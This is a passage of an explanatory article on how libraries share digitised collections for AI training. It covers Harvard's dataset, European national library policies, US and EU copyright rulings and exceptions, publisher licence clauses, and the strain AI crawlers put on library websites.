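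The Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections* mentions using such a model to test whether AI can predict events that happened after its training data ends. The test is valid only if the catalogue dates are right. If a later edition of a 1910 novel were catalogued as 1910, for example, an introduction about the First World War would reveal events the model was supposed to predict. Nearly a third of Harvard's volumes had no usable publication date in their records.

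Developers also found that standard cleaning software, made for web pages, removed too much. Keeping only the English text would discard half of the collection, and deleting every repeated passage would leave gaps in books. In August 2026 the Harvard team released a second version with 217 billion tokens. It labels each paragraph's language, separates indexes and title pages from the main text, and marks repeated paragraphs without deleting them. Users can then decide what to leave out, depending on whether they are, for example, studying Latin or building an English chatbot.

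### What national libraries offer

In July 2026 the Conference of European National Librarians (CENL), whose members are the directors of Europe's national libraries, asked each library about its text datasets and how they relate to commercial and non-commercial AI models. CENL's *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026) defines datasets broadly to include bulk downloads and controlled access for approved users, provided that people can do more than browse one item at a time. *Text Datasets and AI Models in European National Libraries* (Lu, Ridge and Moreux, 2026) presents an excerpt of early results, and CENL plans a white paper.

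CENL wanted one reply per library. That is a good way to compare policies, but it gives a library with one small newspaper collection the same weight as the Bibliothèque nationale de France. Even if most libraries reported allowing commercial use, most of Europe's digitised text might not be available to companies.

The Dutch national library, the KB, restricts commercial AI training on its main digital collections. In a librarians' discussion begun by Padilla (2026), *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests*, Steven Claeyssens, who works at the KB, attributed the limits to its agreements with publishers. The KB could not have put their newspapers and magazines online without their consent.

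Norway's national library has tried to overcome the same obstacle by negotiating with rights holders. Its researchers trained Norwegian models with and without copyrighted material and reported in 2024 that newspapers and non-fiction improved the models, while fiction may have made them slightly worse. In slides from a library conference, Brygfjeld (2025) describes the negotiations, which the government asked the library to hold. The parties first agreed on principles, such as which types and ages of material to include, who could use it and how to license the resulting models. They then turned to formal agreements and compensation, for which Parliament had to find a budget. Negotiation is slow, but it can give developers modern Norwegian text that a collection of old books would lack.

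The National Library of Korea plans to go further than Harvard by releasing text for AI training to private companies as well as the government, according to The Asia Business Daily. The library is converting works whose copyright has expired or whose owners have given permission, and will offer them through a section of its website called the Shared Library. It is working with the science ministry, which wants a Korean-made model that understands the nuances of Korean. The one-click books now arriving through legal deposit shouldn't contaminate the out-of-copyright part of this release, since the works in that part long predate chatbots.

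Open Future's *European Books Data Commons* (2026) proposes something similar for Europe, which would provide the full text of millions of public domain books from many libraries in forms suited to AI developers. Old contracts could hinder this. Noroozian and colleagues point out that companies which handle digitised public domain literature often claim exclusive rights to use it for AI training. Under European law, exclusive rights that a public library gives a company in return for digitisation should generally last no more than ten years, so some of these obstacles should disappear with time.

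### American law from HathiTrust to Bartz

American law has no specific exception for AI training. Courts instead apply fair use, which lets people copy without permission in some circumstances. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was taken and the effect on the work's market.

The most helpful precedent for libraries is *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014). Universities had let Google scan millions of their books, many still in copyright, and HathiTrust made the text searchable. For a copyrighted book, a search showed only the page numbers where a word appeared and how often it appeared. A federal appeals court held that this was fair use. HathiTrust had to copy whole books to build the index, but the index served a different purpose from the books and could not substitute for buying one.

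Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, treats library digitisation for text analysis as comparable to AI training. The comparison is reasonable, because both involve copying books to extract information about them. But a chatbot can also generate new writing, such as a novel, which HathiTrust's index could not. The HathiTrust ruling therefore gives much more protection to a library that analyses its own scans than to one that gives them to a company building a commercial chatbot. Cohen, who has proposed a library-led training set of books, likewise considers fair use better established for non-profit research than for commercial AI.

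*Bartz v. Anthropic* dealt with the commercial case. Three authors sued the company behind the Claude chatbot, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and later bought millions of printed ones to scan. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup considered each step separately:

- Training the model on books was fair use, because the purpose was so different from reading them.
- Scanning the books that Anthropic had bought was fair use too. The company destroyed each printed copy and kept the scan in its place, without giving the scan to anyone else.
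- Downloading pirated books and keeping them in a permanent central library was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them.

A library can't simply copy Anthropic's approach to bought books. It would normally keep the printed book as well as the scan, and giving the scan to an AI company would be the kind of sharing Anthropic avoided. In 2024 another court rejected the Internet Archive's practice of scanning printed books and lending the scans, even though the Archive aimed to lend no more copies than it owned in print.

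Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 a book for some 482,000 books, 91% of which authors or publishers had claimed. The number of books is far below seven million partly because the settlement covered only those that met conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office. According to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), the judge rejected objections that the sum was too small. The settlement ended the case before an appeal court could consider whether Alsup was right about training.

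### The newest American rulings

Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but only because the authors had brought too little evidence that the company's models harmed their sales. He thought authors with better evidence would often win, because a model trained on books can flood the market with competing ones. The recent studies of AI-written books on Amazon are the sort of evidence he had in mind. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both decisions depended on the facts presented in each case.

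In September 2026 a federal appeal court ruled against Ross Intelligence, an AI developer that had trained a legal research tool on Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case". It held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross's use wasn't fair use, because Ross used them for a very similar purpose to Westlaw's and wanted to compete directly with it.

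The American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries joined a brief supporting Ross, led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025). Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The criticism has some merit, because many headnotes restate a legal rule in nearly the only words available.

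For libraries, the ruling is mainly a warning about the databases they license. A university that trained a public search tool on a vendor's abstracts would now have a weak defense in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, where the decision binds federal courts. The ruling has much less bearing on chatbots trained on novels. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, though lawyers expect to argue about the court's reasoning in cases that do. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November, American courts had not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work.

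### Buying used books and cutting them up

Documents from the Bartz case, which The Washington Post reported on in January 2026, show that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on a book-scanning effort it called Project Panama. The company bought books in bulk from second-hand dealers, and contractors cut off the spines, ran the loose pages through fast scanners and sent the paper for recycling. Google had photographed Harvard's books without taking them apart, which is slower but lets the library put them back on the shelf.

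Alsup's ruling describes the purchases as millions of printed books, often used, but doesn't list the titles, so outsiders can't check whether any were rare. Most probably weren't, because bulk dealers mainly sell books that exist in thousands of copies. But they also sell some books that libraries have discarded, which can include local histories and small-press poetry that few people ever bought. If one in 1,000 of two million books had fewer than five copies left in libraries, 2,000 of the books would be scarce.

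A careful buyer could search WorldCat for each title before cutting books up for scanning, and set the scarce ones aside. This would be quick for books with an ISBN, but older books would need a search by title and author. Libraries can run the same check before discarding books. Scanning doesn't save handwritten notes or bindings, and if the only scan is on a company's private server, readers lose access to the text too.

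### Two exceptions in European law

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive explicitly covers text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Kochetkov (2026) explains in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that Articles 3 and 4 create separate exceptions, which differ in who can use them and for what purpose.

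| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, including libraries | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any, including commercial |
| Lawful access to the work | Required | Required |
| Can the rights holder opt out? | No | Yes |
| Can a contract forbid it? | No | Yes |

Suppose a national library in Belgium wants to train a program to correct errors in its scans of 1980s newspapers, which are still in copyright. If the project is scientific research, Article 3 lets the library copy the newspapers for that purpose, even if their publishers object, and store the copies securely so that others can verify the results. But the exception covers only copying and extraction, so the library can't put the newspapers online as a dataset.

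A company that wanted to train a commercial chatbot on the same newspapers would have to rely on Article 4, which requires lawful access and applies only if the publishers have not reserved their rights. Neither article requires the library to supply the files. The library can't opt out on a publisher's behalf, though it can restrict access to its own website.

For works available online, a rights holder can opt out in machine-readable form, for example with an instruction in a website's code. This works badly for library copies, because a publisher might put the instruction on its own website while a library's scan of the same newspaper carries none. According to MLex, a summary of replies from EU governments lists two main obstacles to licensing: a lack of workable opt-outs, and rights holders' inability to find out what companies have used.

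The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs and publish a summary of their training content. Kochetkov notes that this summary is rights holders' only routine source of information, as they have no independent way to inspect the data. The Belgian publishers could not tell from a summary that mentioned "digitised newspapers" whether theirs were included.

European courts are also still deciding how far the exceptions extend. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. It held that the mining exception covers copying for analysis but not storing the lyrics in a model. Before a library releases a model it has trained on copyrighted text, it should therefore test whether the model repeats long passages, even if Article 3 covered the training.

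### When a licence forbids what the law allows

University libraries license much of their online content from publishers. *Research Library Collections and AI* explains that both licence agreements and copyright law govern databases of journals, e-books and digitised newspapers. A licence can forbid uses that copyright law would permit.

For example, a medical researcher in Ohio might want to train a small model to find reports of drug side effects in 50,000 journal articles. The HathiTrust ruling gives her a good argument for fair use. But if her university's licence prohibits putting articles into any AI tool, training the model would breach the licence, and the publisher could suspend access for the whole campus. She could argue that copyright law overrides the clause, but American courts disagree about this, and few libraries would risk losing a major journal collection to test the argument.

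A colleague doing the same research at a public university in France would be better off, because the European directive makes contract terms unenforceable if they contradict Article 3. Article 4 has no such protection, so a drug company in Paris would still have to obey the clause.

Publishers have a commercial reason for these clauses. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal in 2024 to give Microsoft access to its content for an initial fee of more than $10 million. If subscribers uploaded the same articles to a chatbot whose developer kept them for training, the publisher would have less to sell. But that concern doesn't justify banning a model that runs on the university's own computers and never leaves them.

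Librarians at the University of California have published sample license terms that let researchers use AI tools with licensed material if they take reasonable security measures. Researchers may not use the material to build competing commercial products or pass it on to others. These terms give researchers most of what they need while protecting the publisher's sales, so they are a reasonable opening offer.

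A licence that bans "artificial intelligence" also needs to define the term, because otherwise the ban could cover the software that ranks search results or reads an article aloud to a blind student. Many libraries ask for a clause saying that nothing in the licence limits fair use. This clause is useful, but a court might give more weight to a specific ban on AI elsewhere in the contract, so the library should also get the ban itself removed or narrowed. Small libraries can seldom insist on this alone and usually do better by negotiating as a group.

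### Crawlers on library websites

Many AI developers send out crawlers to copy whatever is on a library's website instead of asking for a dataset. The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed its members in spring 2025 and received 66 replies. More than 90% of respondents had encountered aggressive bots, usually more than once a week, and the traffic often slowed their repositories or knocked them offline.

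The GLAM-E Lab, a project that helps cultural institutions share their collections, published a similar study in June 2025. Thirty-nine of the 43 institutions that answered its survey had seen a recent increase in traffic. Twenty-seven blamed bots gathering AI training data, and another seven thought such bots might be contributing. Many hadn't noticed the growth until it overwhelmed their servers.

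Institutions with a crawler problem were more likely to answer either survey, so the true share of affected sites may be lower. The bots' purpose is also partly a guess, because many operators hide their identities. But larger sites with better records report the same problem. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, found that 65% of its most expensive traffic came from crawlers and that bandwidth for downloading images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, according to Noroozian and colleagues. In October 2025 Wikimedia reported that some bots had been disguised as human visitors. After it corrected for them, human visits to Wikipedia were about 8% lower than a year earlier.

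Library catalogues are especially vulnerable to crawlers because they let readers combine filters. A collection with 20 languages, 30 decades and 500 subjects has 300,000 combinations. A person tries a few of them, but a crawler may follow every link, and each one makes the server run a new search.

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it. Libraries have therefore turned to stronger measures, all of which affect some human readers:

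- Blocking a country or a range of addresses stops many bots, along with every honest reader who shares those addresses.
- A program such as Anubis makes each visitor's browser solve a small calculation before loading the page. This costs a crawler a lot over millions of pages, but it can be slow on an old phone and fails if the browser doesn't run scripts.
- Picture puzzles can shut out blind readers.
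- Requiring a login works well, but the library can then see who reads what, which librarians have traditionally tried to avoid.

These defences also stop useful programs, including web archives' crawlers and the search engines that repositories need to index their papers. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, reported in January 2026 that 241 news sites had disallowed at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. Most of the sites belonged to the owner of USA Today. Some publishers feared that AI companies would take their articles from the Archive. If those sites later delete or change a story, historians may have no record of the original.

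Noroozian and colleagues want technical standards that distinguish AI crawlers from search engines and archives. Such standards would help with companies that identify their bots honestly. For the others, a library could offer a single bulk download. Fetching Harvard's public domain books page by page would take well over 350 million requests, so a developer who wanted them would save time by downloading the dataset. But crawlers that collect indiscriminately may never detect the dataset.

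### Opening collections or withholding them

Supporters of opening collections argue that AI companies will get books anyway, so opening them mainly affects who else can use them. Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* (2026) says that access to books has so far depended on which companies could afford to license, scrape or otherwise acquire them, while academics and small public interest groups were mostly left out. The argument for opening collections is persuasive for public domain books. Google already has its scans of Harvard's collection, so withholding the text would have hurt Google's smaller rivals and university researchers much more than Google.

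Readers of smaller languages have a further reason to want open collections. Commercial developers may see little profit in building models that handle Norwegian well, and much of the best Norwegian text is in the national library. The same could be true of older forms of Korean. If libraries withhold this material, people who use these languages may get worse tools or have to use English ones.

Opponents reply that libraries would be helping companies that have treated authors badly. After a meeting of national library directors about AI, CENL (2026) described generative AI's attack on copyright as an attack on libraries too. Libraries depend on authors and publishers to supply books and permit their digitisation. The KB's agreements show how much a library can put online when publishers trust it, and a library that gave copyrighted scans to an AI company could lose that trust. This is a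 strong argument for asking permission, as Norway did, but it hardly applies to books whose authors died a century ago.

Noroozian and colleagues also object that open collections subsidise AI companies, which take the text while libraries pay for the scanning, the catalogue and the servers. Models may not even direct readers to the source. Kochetkov cites a finding that more than 30% of answers from leading chatbots with web search gave no attribution. A library could reasonably charge companies for the cost of delivering large files, or ask them to return any corrected text. Boston Public Library instead accepted OpenAI's support for digitising its collections and made clear that the results would be available to everyone.

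Some material is unsuitable for open release regardless of copyright. Padilla leans towards openness but would make exceptions for Indigenous data and oral histories, where libraries have responsibilities to the communities. A woman who recorded her memories of a strike for a local archive in 1975 may have expected a few historians to listen to the tape, but she could not have agreed to let a company train a model on her voice. A library can take a recording off its website if her family complains, but Noroozian and colleagues warn that there is no effective way to remove material from a model that people have already downloaded.
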